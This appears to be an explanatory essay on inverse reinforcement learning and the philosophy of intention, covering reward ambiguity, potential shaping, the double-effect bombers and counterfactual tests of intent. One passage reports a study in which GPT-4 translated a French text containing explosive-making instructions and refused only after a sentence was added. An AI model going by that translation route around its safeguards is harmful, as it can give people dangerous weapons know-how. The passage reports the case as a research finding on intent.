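# Varying environments and designing demonstrations to separate goals from side effects

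## Inferring aims from behaviour in one setting

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. A learner watches a demonstrator and looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour. Either may be a person or a program, and the demonstrator may also be an animal. A reward function gives each situation a number for how much the demonstrator values it, positive for what it seeks and negative for what it avoids. The problem is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

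Researchers were trying to infer aims from behaviour before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal policy, and then to economists in the 1970s who tried to infer utilities from choices. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it, intended for teaching machines skills by example and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

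Inferring a reward from behaviour is harder than copying the behaviour, but copied behaviour is only useful in the setting where it was observed. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, quotes Ng and Russell, who prefer to infer the reward because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, someone who knows that a driver hates sudden braking can guess how that driver will behave on a road neither of them has seen. This works only if the learner finds the right reward function, and Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy.

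An environment consists of the states a demonstrator can be in, the actions available to it, and the dynamics, which are the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. It does not include a reward. A policy is a rule giving the demonstrator's action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the demonstrator gives to later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.8 a reward ten steps away counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from there onwards, and an optimal policy maximises this total from every state.

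Textbook IRL assumes that the learner knows the environment completely and knows the demonstrator's whole policy, including what it would do in states where nobody has yet seen it. These generous assumptions are useful because any ambiguity that remains cannot come from a shortage of data.

### A courier and a flowerbed

A courier stands at the depot with a parcel for a house 10 steps away. Delivering it is worth 40 to the courier and each step costs 1. The only path runs across a flowerbed. Crossing the bed has some weight w for the courier, negative if they mind flattening the tulips and positive if they rather enjoy it, and the learner knows only that w lies somewhere between −16 and +16. The courier can walk or stay at the depot, and staying earns nothing. (The walk is short, so the sums leave out discounting.)

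Walking earns the courier 40 − 10 + w, or 30 + w. That is 14 for a courier who hates trampling flowers as much as the range permits (w = −16), 30 for an indifferent one (w = 0), and 46 for one who loves it (w = 16). All of these exceed zero, so the courier would take the same walk for any w in the range, and a hundred more deliveries along the same path would teach the learner nothing more about w.

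The learner can still infer a lower bound on w from the walk. Since 30 + w must be at least zero, w is at least −30. That bound is useless here because the range already excluded values that low, but had the parcel been worth only 20, the same walk would have ruled out every w below −10. The learner can also infer bounds from what the courier passes up. If there is a café three steps off the path and the courier never goes in, a visit is worth at most as much as avoiding the six steps there and back. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that the reward can be almost anything where an optimal demonstrator never goes, provided that going there would not have increased the demonstrator's total reward.

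An aim is an effect for the sake of which someone acts. A side effect is one they foresee but that is neither the aim nor a means to it. The learner in this story could tell that the parcel was the courier's aim and the flattened flowers a side effect because the story fixed the parcel's value at 40. Suppose instead that the learner knows only that each step has a value of −1, and that w has no limits. The learner can then infer from the walk that the parcel and the flowerbed are together worth at least 10, but not how the total is divided between them. A courier who values the parcel at 0 and trampling the flowers at 40 would make the same walk and carry the same parcel.

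### The region of rewards that fit

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy in a given environment. Their result is short enough to derive.

Let R be the list of rewards, one number per state. For each action a, the table P_a has a row for each state, giving the probabilities of the next state if the demonstrator takes a there. P_π is the corresponding table when the demonstrator follows its policy π. The value of a state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ, so the list of values V satisfies V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

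Now compare actions. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the demonstrator's own action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. The reward of the present state drops out of the comparison, because the demonstrator collects it whatever it does next. So P_πV must be at least P_aV for every a, and putting in the formula for V gives

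(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The learner knows everything in this expression except R. Because R enters only linearly, each row of the condition restricts the possible rewards to one side of a flat boundary. The rewards that satisfy every row form a convex region. More recent work calls this region the feasible set, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as all the objectives the expert may be optimising.

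The smallest interesting case has two states, indoors and in the garden. A person chooses at each step where to be next, and always chooses the garden. The matrix condition then reduces to one inequality: the garden's reward must be at least the reward of being indoors. If we plot the two rewards on a plane, half the plane satisfies this inequality. The rewards in that half could belong to a person who loves the garden (5 against 0), a person who is miserable in both places but less so in the garden (−3 against −90), or a person for whom both are worth nothing.

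An all-zero reward is a solution to every problem. Setting R to zero turns each inequality into 0 ≥ 0, whatever the environment or policy. A demonstrator who is indifferent to everything could follow any policy, including the observed one. Requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than every other would rule out the all-zero reward, but as Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, it would still allow rewards arbitrarily close to zero, such as that of a gardener who prefers the garden by a thousandth of a point.

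Watching more people in the same environment doesn't help much either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators in one environment and keeps only the rewards under which each performs about as well as the learner has reason to believe. This set of rewards is certain to shrink when a new demonstrator tries actions or visits states that no earlier one did, and does so with sufficiently little loss. A second courier who follows the same path does nothing new, so they don't meet that condition. Even with new behaviour, a reward that is the same everywhere stays in the set however many demonstrators are added.

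Ng and Russell's response was to choose a point in the region by rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and they subtracted a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for large rewards. Both preferences are reasonable, but when applied to the courier's single choice at the depot, they never give the flowerbed a negative reward. The margin is 30 + w, and the penalty on the flowerbed is the weight times the size of w. If the weight is below 1, the rule picks w = +16. If it is above 1, the rule picks w = 0. A courier who dislikes walking on the tulips is therefore judged to be either indifferent to it or fond of it, depending on the weight the learner chose.

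Simulations in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) support this worry. Amin and Singh put an agent in a maze of a hundred squares, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and used Ng and Russell's rule to infer these rewards from the agent's complete policy. They tried a hundred random mazes and ten settings of the penalty. Even the best combination, chosen in hindsight, got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 points on average, over half the largest reward in the maze.

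### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh's more lasting contribution was to sort the ambiguity into a kind that does not matter and a kind that does.

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment one could build on the same states. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number yields an equivalent function, just as counting in cents instead of dollars changes no one's choices. Adding the same constant to every state's reward does too, because the demonstrator receives it at every step whatever they do. With γ = 0.8, for example, an extra point per state adds 5 to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 are therefore equivalent. Amin and Singh also prove that, for rewards attached to states, no other changes preserve the optimal policies in every environment.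 They call the ambiguity between equivalent reward functions representational.

Whether adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless does depend on the task never ending. If the courier's task ends at the customer's door and staying at the depot still earns nothing, adding 2 to every step turns a penalty of 1 into a gain of 1, and a courier with a choice of routes would start taking the longer one. In this example, the penalty for a step fixes the units of reward, and the zero for staying put fixes the starting point. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about scale. When the demonstrator also works for task rewards that the learner knows, such as a published fee, those rewards fix the scale, and only the constant shift remains undetermined.

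Constant rewards, including the all-zero one, need a separate exemption because no sequence of observations can rule them out, as explained above. Amin and Singh therefore do not require a learner to recognise a demonstrator who has no preferences. This is fair, because an indifferent demonstrator may happen to act just like one with real preferences, and a method guaranteed to identify the first would have to misjudge the second.

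All other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but the learner has not yet seen a setting where they do. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a small grid maze in which an agent takes the shortest route from any starting point to a square x and stays there. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less than x, and choose a shortest route through y when there is one. Both explanations fit the same routes, so observing the agent in this maze can't show whether it values y.

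Moving the maze's walls can reveal whether the agent values y as well as x. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that it does. In a third, the agent gives up on x and goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. This choice also gives a lower bound on y's value relative to x's. Suppose the distances are exactly 11 and 4 and the agent stays wherever it arrives. Then choosing y means that γ^4 times the reward at y is at least γ^11 times the reward at x. With the discount factor of 0.8 from Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x.

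The courier's w is ambiguous in the experimental sense. A courier with w = −16 is indistinguishable from one with w = +16 on the town's one existing path, but the two would act differently if the town had another path. A learner free to lay out such paths can find w with a fairly short search.

### Potential shaping

A learner can also be wrong about what someone wants by mistaking a step towards the aim for the aim itself.

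One example is a chain of three states. A person starts in a hall, can take a key from a drawer, and can then use the key to open a chest, which ends the episode. They can also wait at each stage. They want only the chest's contents, worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. They fetch the key and open the chest without delay.

We can now alter the reward by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Here the potential is 10 for holding the key and 0 for the hall and for the opened chest.

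| Move | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch the key | 0 | 9 |
| Wait with the key in hand | 0 | −1 |
| Open the chest | 10 | 0 |

The second person gets 9 for picking up the key, gets nothing for opening the chest, and mildly dislikes waiting with the key in hand. They behave exactly as the first person does. From the hall, both can expect a total of 9. Once they have the key, both do better by 1 if they open the chest at once than if they wait a turn first. Their behaviour matches because the added terms cancel along any route. The amount a state's potential adds on arrival is subtracted, with the proper discounting, on departure. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no choice of action affects that.

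Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this kind of change to the reward, known as potential shaping, to speed up learning. A program that is rewarded only at the end of a long task learns slowly, and shaping lets its designer add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The paper also proves that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward can make the best policy suboptimal in some environment. Because shaping doesn't affect the best behaviour, an IRL learner that sees only behaviour cannot tell whether the reward includes shaping, and so cannot remove it.

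As long as the drawer contains a key, the two people act alike, and it doesn't matter which of them is in the hall. But suppose the learner has recorded the altered reward in the usual way, as a number of points for each action in each state, with 9 points for going to the drawer, and somebody then removes the key. Going to the drawer now leads back to the hall empty-handed, so under the original reward the person has no reason to go. Under the learner's version, going to the drawer still earns 9 points every time, so the learner predicts that the person will keep going back to it forever.

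Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shaped reward of this sort depends on the old dynamics. The 9 points were right only because the drawer led to the key. Attaching the points to the complete move, including where it ends up, would be safe if the learner knew what to enter for moves that never occur in the original environment, such as opening the drawer and finding nothing, but it has no evidence about those. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards may depend on where an action leads, data from one environment can leave the learned reward entirely unconstrained at every point where the dynamics of a new environment differ.

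### One policy and any value function you like

The demonstrator so far has been perfect, so its choices show which action is best but not by how much. Much of the literature therefore assumes an entropy-regularised demonstrator, which picks better actions more often but not always, so that the frequencies of its choices carry information about the strength of its preferences. If it goes left 73 times in a hundred and right 27 times, the learner can infer from the odds how much better left is, in units of the demonstrator's noisiness. Skalse and colleagues confirm that a much smaller family of rewards is compatible with a noisy policy than with an optimal one.

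It is still a large family, and Cao and colleagues describe it exactly. Let π(a|s) be the observed frequency of action a in state s, and let λ be the demonstrator's noisiness, which the learner is assumed to know. Now choose any function v whatever, one number for each state. There is exactly one reward function under which the demonstrator's best noisy policy is π and the value of each state is v:

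f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state).

The learner can choose any v. It can assign a high value to the hall and a low value to the chest, or the reverse, and the formula will return a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. This is because v measures how good it is to be in a state, while frequencies only compare actions within a state and so contain no information about v.

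Cao and colleagues give an intuition for this result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action frequencies in each state add up to 1, so a complete policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. On a ten-by-ten grid with five possible moves, there are 500 rewards to find and the policy supplies 400 numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom. This freedom is again potential shaping. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that shaping leaves a noisy demonstrator's policy unchanged too. Building on the theorem of Cao and colleagues, they also show that no other change to the reward does so in a fixed environment.

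If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is λ times the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. This reward describes a demonstrator that ignores the future and values fetching keys and opening chests for their own sake. It fits the data as well as any other account, and Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. Fu and colleagues tested a similar reward, which scores each action by how it compares with the demonstrator's usual behaviour in that state. In several of their tests, it did little more than encourage imitation of the demonstrator, even after they had changed the environment so that imitation no longer worked.

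The obvious remedy is to rule out such rewards by assuming that reward depends only on the state. On the grid, there are then 100 unknowns and 400 observations. Fu and colleagues prove that, when the true reward has this form and the dynamics meet a certain technical condition, a learner can recover it from one environment up to a constant. This is the strongest positive result for single settings, but it relies heavily on the technical condition. One way to meet that condition is to let the demonstrator stand still anywhere in an environment where every state stays within reach. A noisy courier with that freedom would show whether they liked the tulips by dawdling among them or hurrying through, so the setting already contains choices that separate the value of the flowerbed from the value of the parcel. The courier with one path and no permission to stop has no such choices, so restricting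 rewards to states does not help a learner watching them.

Noise alone doesn't let the learner identify w either. If we treat the whole walk as a single choice and set λ to 10, a courier with w = −16 sets out about four times for each time they stay behind, and a courier with w = +16 about a hundred times. With enough observations, a learner could tell the two apart by counting, but only if it knows the parcel is worth 40. Otherwise, the counts determine the sum of the parcel's value and the flowerbed's, but not how much each contributes.

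### Why the key is not like the flowerbed

Shaping moves reward back along the demonstrator's route, from the chest to the key, and so confuses an end with its means, since the key helps open the chest. In the delivery example, the learner instead confuses an aim with a side effect. Flattening the tulips doesn't help complete the delivery, but it happens every time because of where the path runs. Since the two effects always occur together, reward can be moved from one to the other without changing any total the demonstrator could earn.

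On a single path, the two mistakes can look the same formally. Moving 16 points from the delivery to the flowerbed is an instance of potential shaping, since the bed comes before the door. The mistakes differ in which observation would correct them. For the key, someone has to break the link between means and end, by emptying the drawer or leaving the chest unlocked, and see whether the person still goes for the key. Correcting the mistake about the flowers requires providing a way to get one effect without the other.

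Whether this trouble is necessary depends on how the learned reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a question of tolerance, since ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A company that wants a robot to deliver parcels along the same path can pick any w in the range and get the same deliveries. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) observes that many well-known IRL methods ignore the ambiguity because their applications tolerated it, and that it became a practical problem when researchers used a learned reward in a new environment. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which described the same hazard in economics. People's decision rules shift when a policy changes the conditions they face, so a model fitted to the old rules predicts the new ones poorly.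 For the robot, the change might be a gravel path around the flowerbed that is eight steps longer. A courier with w = −16 would always take the new path, but a robot that had settled on w = 0 would still go through the flowerbed.

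## Aims, means and side effects

How much someone values an effect and whether they act to bring it about are separate questions. A learner could know exactly how the courier feels about flattening tulips and still not know whether the courier crosses the flowerbed in order to flatten them. Philosophers have long tried to explain what it means to act for the sake of something.

Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, illustrates the basic terms with a trip to the shops. You choose to drive there in order to get food, so getting food is your aim. Reaching the shops is a means, because it leads to the food. You know the drive will also wear down your tyres, but you didn't choose it for that reason, so the wear is a side effect. Philosophers say that a person intends their aims and means, and merely foresees the side effects. Delaney (2006), in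 *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, explains that something is a means because it helps to cause the aim or some earlier stage of the plan. The tyre wear is not a means, because it doesn't help you get food.

Much of the modern discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). We speak of intending to do something tomorrow, of doing something intentionally, and of the intention with which somebody acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has different senses in these cases. She looked for the intention with which somebody acts by repeatedly asking "Why?". In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. When asked why, he answers that he is moving the handle to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. He also casts a shadow on the ground,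 but he doesn't mention it in any of his answers.

A learner who can only watch doesn't get those answers. Someone who knew about the poison but pumped only for the wages would move the handle in the same way, and poison the same people, as someone who pumped in order to poison them. To tell them apart, the learner needs a situation in which they would behave differently.

### Two bombers

Michael Bratman described such situations in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), using the example of two wartime pilots. Di Nucci quotes the case at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrify the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the bombs will also kill the children in the school next door, and he has worried about this but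 decided that the military gain outweighs it. If it is the same school, the two pilots drop their bombs in roughly the same place and kill the same children.

Moral philosophers use the pair to discuss the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine is that causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says he is less interested in the moral claim than in the everyday psychology underlying it.

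Bratman identified three marks of an intention, and Terror Bomber's attitude to the deaths has all of them:

- An intention raises practical problems. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full. Strategic Bomber has no reason to think about it.
- An intention rules out conflicting plans. If moving some troops would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children, Terror Bomber has a reason not to move them, and Strategic Bomber doesn't.
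- An intention guides action as circumstances change. If the children move to a school across town, Terror Bomber follows them, while Strategic Bomber flies to the plant as before.

All three marks concern what the pilots would do if something were different, so film of the raid would not reveal them. An observer could reveal them by moving the children and watching how the pilots respond.

Strategic Bomber doesn't follow the children, which shows that he was not trying to kill them, but he might still regret their deaths, be indifferent to them or welcome them. To find out which, we can change the situation again, for instance by giving him the option of attacking at night, when the school is empty but the flight is more dangerous. He will accept some extra danger if he minds the deaths enough, but not if he is indifferent to them. Michael Walzer, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,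 argued that people who cause harm as a side effect have a duty to accept such risks. Pruss (2018) suggests a similar exercise for Alice, who foresees a CEO's death as a side effect of what she does and cannot help feeling gleeful about it. If she would go to some trouble to prevent the death, her attitude to it is negative on balance, despite her glee.

### The deletion test

These cases suggest a general test, which is to ask whether the agent would still do the same act without one of its effects. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, applies the test to someone putting a coin into a coffee machine. Doing so produces a coffee, uses up water and electricity, and costs the buyer a coin. The buyer would probably keep using the machine if it stopped wasting resources, but would stop if it no longer made coffee.

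Moral judgement distorts our sense of what people intend, so we can't simply rely on it. The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. We tend to call the death a side effect if the driver did it to save five people, but we are more tempted to call it intended if the driver did it to save a rare wildflower, although the causal structure is the same.

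Written out in full, the deletion test is an argument with four premises:

1. The agent expected the act to have the effect.
2. In the imagined case the effect is missing, the agent knows this, and nothing else is different.
3. The agent decides afresh in the imagined case, and acts only if the remaining reasons are good enough.
4. In the imagined case, the agent would not act.

The conclusion is that the agent acted for the effect, either as an aim or as a means.

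The premise about expectation excludes accidents. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not run the pedestrian over to kill his uncle.

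The requirement that nothing else be different is hard to meet. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added a sentence saying that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. But the added sentence also named the explosive in plain English, which, as Ward and colleagues point out, may have changed what the model took the text to be, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The refusal therefore does not show that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, even though it stopped once that outcome was certain.

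The test can also err in the other direction, by missing an aim. An agent that would still act without an effect may have been aiming at it anyway, if another reason was enough by itself. Someone who would have taken a job for the salary alone, or for the colleagues alone, would still take it without one of them.

For this reason, Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, states the test in terms of reasons instead of actions. She asks whether the absence of the effect would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to switch to another act that does have the effect. An agent may have such a reason and go ahead anyway because other reasons outweigh it. Pruss (2011) also uses a test based on reasons, under which someone did not intend an effect if all the reasons that actually moved them could have moved them just as strongly had they not foreseen it. Strategic Bomber meets this condition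 because his reasons all concern the munitions plant.

Reasons are harder to observe than actions, but Kamm describes two ways to identify them. One is to read the records of how people reached a decision. The other is to look for cases where people switch between plans that are otherwise equally good. If an army repeatedly rejects plans that would spare civilians and chooses plans that would kill them but are no more effective militarily, then killing civilians is one of its aims, even though every attack also serves a military purpose.

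A learner can infer a lot from a choice between otherwise equal plans, but the choice can reveal slight preferences as well as aims, because even the slightest preference is enough to decide it. A pilot who would never have flown a mission for the sake of the deaths might still pick the deadlier of two otherwise equal plans out of mild hatred of the enemy. His choice shows that he likes this effect and picked the plan for it, but not that he was acting for it on earlier missions, when he had no such choice.

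### Blocking an effect

Compagno turns the deletion test into an experiment. The test addresses what he calls the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference, or inference about what an action is for. All the effects of an action occur together, so even someone who knew every cause and effect involved could not tell which effects the agent wanted.

His main example is sport. In his simplified model, practising sport makes people lose weight, losing weight makes them fit, and being fit makes them live longer. Practising sport also wins them medals, by a separate route. An observer guesses that people practise sport to be fit. Compagno lists three kinds of "confounding effect" that could be the true aim instead:

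- A further effect comes after the guessed aim. People may want to live longer, and fitness may only be a means to that.
- A mediating effect comes before the guessed aim. People may want to lose weight and not care about being fit.
- A parallel effect lies on a separate branch. People may want medals.

Compagno's remedy is "interference", which means blocking an effect and watching whether the action stops. To find out whether people practise sport for medals, a researcher could randomly divide athletes into two groups, bar one group from competitions, and compare how much the groups train. An ordinary causal experiment would instead stop people training and count their medals, which would show that training leads to medals but not why people train. When an experiment is impossible, he suggests comparing people who do and don't enter competitions, while adjusting for anything that affects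 both training and medals, such as age.

Interference works the same way for further and parallel effects, which a researcher can block while leaving fitness alone. A mediating effect needs different treatment because, in this model, preventing weight loss would also prevent fitness and everything that follows from it. If people then stopped training, they might have wanted weight loss, fitness or something that fitness leads to. Compagno instead leaves the mediating effect in place and blocks the guessed aim. In his example, a diet without protein lets people lose weight but not become fit. If they keep training on the diet, they were not doing it for fitness or for anything that fitness leads to. Emptying the chest would similarly show whether somebody wants a key for its own sake.

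The following table shows what would happen to an athlete with a single aim under each kind of interference.

| The athlete's aim | Block medals | Block long life | Block fitness | Block weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | trains | trains | trains | stops |
| Fitness | trains | trains | stops | stops |
| Long life | trains | stops | stops | stops |
| Medals | stops | trains | trains | trains |

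Every row is different, so a researcher who tried all four could identify the aim. The first three columns are enough if the athlete has exactly one of these aims.

In practice, interference rarely blocks only one effect. Compagno proposes blocking long life by making people smoke, but smoking also damages fitness, so an athlete who then gave up training might have wanted either. More seriously, the table assumes a single aim. An athlete might want both fitness and medals, with either one being enough reason to train. This athlete would keep training under all four kinds of interference, and a researcher who relied on the first three columns would wrongly conclude that the aim was weight loss. Compagno treats continued training as evidence that the blocked effect was not a reason for it, which is wrong for this athlete. Only blocking both medals and fitness would make the athlete stop.

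### Guaranteeing an effect

Ward and colleagues ask what the agent would do if the effect were going to happen anyway, rather than what it would do if the act no longer had that effect. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

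Their formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′. Let Y be a set of outcomes, and let U be the total reward. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values π would have given it]

and no smaller part of Y satisfies the condition. E stands for the expected value according to the agent's own beliefs. In words, Y is a smallest set of outcomes such that, if the agent could have them without following π, some alternative would be at least as good.

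When the values of different effects simply add up, guaranteeing a single effect gives the same answer as deleting it. Suppose an act brings effects worth A and B, and the alternative is worth C. If the second effect is deleted, the agent compares A with C. If it is guaranteed, the agent compares A + B with C + B, and B cancels out. The definition solves the problem of several aims because it considers sets of effects.

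Suppose fitness and medals are worth 10 each to the athlete, and an evening at home is worth 4. Training is then worth 20. If only one of the two effects is guaranteed without training, staying at home is worth 14, so the athlete still trains. If both are guaranteed, staying at home is worth 24, and the athlete stops training. The smallest set of guaranteed effects that makes the athlete stop contains both fitness and medals, so the athlete intends both.

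The requirement that the set be as small as possible excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, none of which would be enough by itself. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Adding the mailing list to the set makes no difference to whether she would donate, so she doesn't intend to be on it.

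The full definition applies the same requirement to circumstances. Ward and colleagues consider an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward whenever the user is watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the algorithm earns the reward whatever it recommended. The algorithm intends the user to watch in the cases where its recommendation makes a difference, but not in the others. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent never intends an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

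All this requires knowing the agent's rewards and beliefs. A learner who knows neither can use the behavioural version of the definition, in which the agent intends an outcome if its behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that this version matches the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and departs from an alternative only when doing so is strictly better. They acknowledge that checking every set of outcomes is usually impossible, since an action with ten effects has 1,023 sets. The experiments on infants and animals described later mostly test one or two effects at a time.

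### Acting because of an effect

Kamm describes a case in which the deletion test identifies an aim that the agents don't have. Pilots plan to bomb a military facility, which will also kill some civilians. The raid is worthwhile only because the surviving civilians will be too busy grieving to rebuild the facility quickly. The pilots would therefore call it off if they learned that no civilians would die, so the deletion test implies that they intend the deaths.

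Kamm thinks this is wrong. In her view, the pilots act because the deaths will occur, but not in order to make them occur. Elsewhere she has called this the doctrine of triple effect, since it adds a third category to intended and merely foreseen effects. She compares it to the more ordinary case of somebody who decides to go on living because they will not be in pain, where the absence of pain is a condition of the decision but not its purpose.

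To tell the two apart, Kamm asks what the pilots would do if they bombed the facility, discovered that the civilians had survived, and could still kill them by some easy, safe and undetectable means. Only pilots who had intended the deaths, rather than just counted on them, would then kill the civilians.

Ward and colleagues' definition does not make this distinction. If someone guaranteed the destruction of the facility but not the deaths, the civilians would rebuild it, so the pilots would still have a reason to fly. If someone guaranteed both, the pilots could stay at home. The deaths therefore belong to a smallest set, and the pilots count as intending them.

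Kamm's distinction also creates a problem for reward functions. Suppose the pilots get a reward of 10 for putting the facility out of action for a long time, a penalty of 4 for flying the raid, and a penalty of d for the deaths of the civilians. They fly the raid, so 10 − 4 − d is more than zero, and d is less than 6. Now suppose the facility is in ruins but the civilians have survived. Killing them would add the penalty d but preserve a result worth 10, so pilots who maximise this reward would do it. Kamm's pilots refuse, so no value of d explains both choices. To represent them, the reward function needs a separate penalty for killing people deliberately, which a reward that depends only on whether the civilians are dead cannot include.

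People often refuse to do things that they are content to benefit from. Kamm's pilots, for example, rely on the deaths but won't cause them separately. Even if one calls this inconsistent, a learner needs a reward function that allows for it in order to predict what such people will do.

### From reward to intention

A learner with a suitable reward function and an account of the dynamics can calculate what an agent was trying to achieve. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, works through an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. A plane's owner plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die, but says that their deaths were not the aim.

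Ashton gives the payout a value of 100 and the deaths a value of k, and assumes that the owner could have gone shopping instead, for a value of 1. Planting the bomb is therefore worth 100 + k, so the owner does it whenever k is above −99. Ashton considers only negative values of k, but we can also let k be positive and apply Ward and colleagues' definition to the payout and the deaths.

| Value of the deaths to the owner (k) | Value of planting the bomb | Value of shopping if the payout is guaranteed | Does the owner intend the deaths? |
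|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 50 | 101 | No, and dislikes them |
| 0 | 100 | 101 | No, and is indifferent |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 101 | No, but likes them |
| 50 | 150 | 101 | Yes, along with the payout |

In the first three rows, the guaranteed payout is enough for the owner to go shopping. In the last row, the owner would give up the plan only if both the payout and the deaths were going to happen anyway.

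An intention is therefore different from a positive reward. The owner with k = 0.5 likes the deaths but does not act for them, because the liking is too weak to be worth missing a shopping trip. All four owners intend the explosion, which has no value of its own, because it leads to the payout. A means can even have a negative value, as having a tooth out does for most people. Whether an outcome is intended also depends on what else the agent could have done. If shopping were worth 60 instead of 1, the owner with k = 50 would still plant the bomb, but would not do so if the payout were guaranteed, so the deaths would no longer count as an aim.

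Ashton points out a difficulty with calculations of this kind, which is that they require a value for combinations that could never happen, such as a payout for a plane that is still intact. He also shows that accounts which test one outcome at a time go wrong if the owner has two insurance policies. Either payout would be reason enough to plant the bomb, so blocking one changes nothing, and these accounts wrongly imply that the owner intends neither. Considering sets of outcomes solves this, even if the owner only needs 100 to clear a debt and the second payout is worth nothing extra. In that case, if either payout were guaranteed, the owner might as well go shopping instead of planting the bomb, so each payout counts as intended.

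The law does not excuse the owner just because the deaths were a side effect. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) counts a side effect as "obliquely" intended if it is almost certain to follow either from the act or from the success of the agent's aim. Under the second condition, the owner obliquely intends the deaths even if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, because the deaths are certain if the plan works. Oblique intent does not depend on the agent's rewards, so it applies equally to an owner with k = −50 and one with k = 50. It may therefore help a court decide whom to punish, but it can't help a learner find out what somebody wants.

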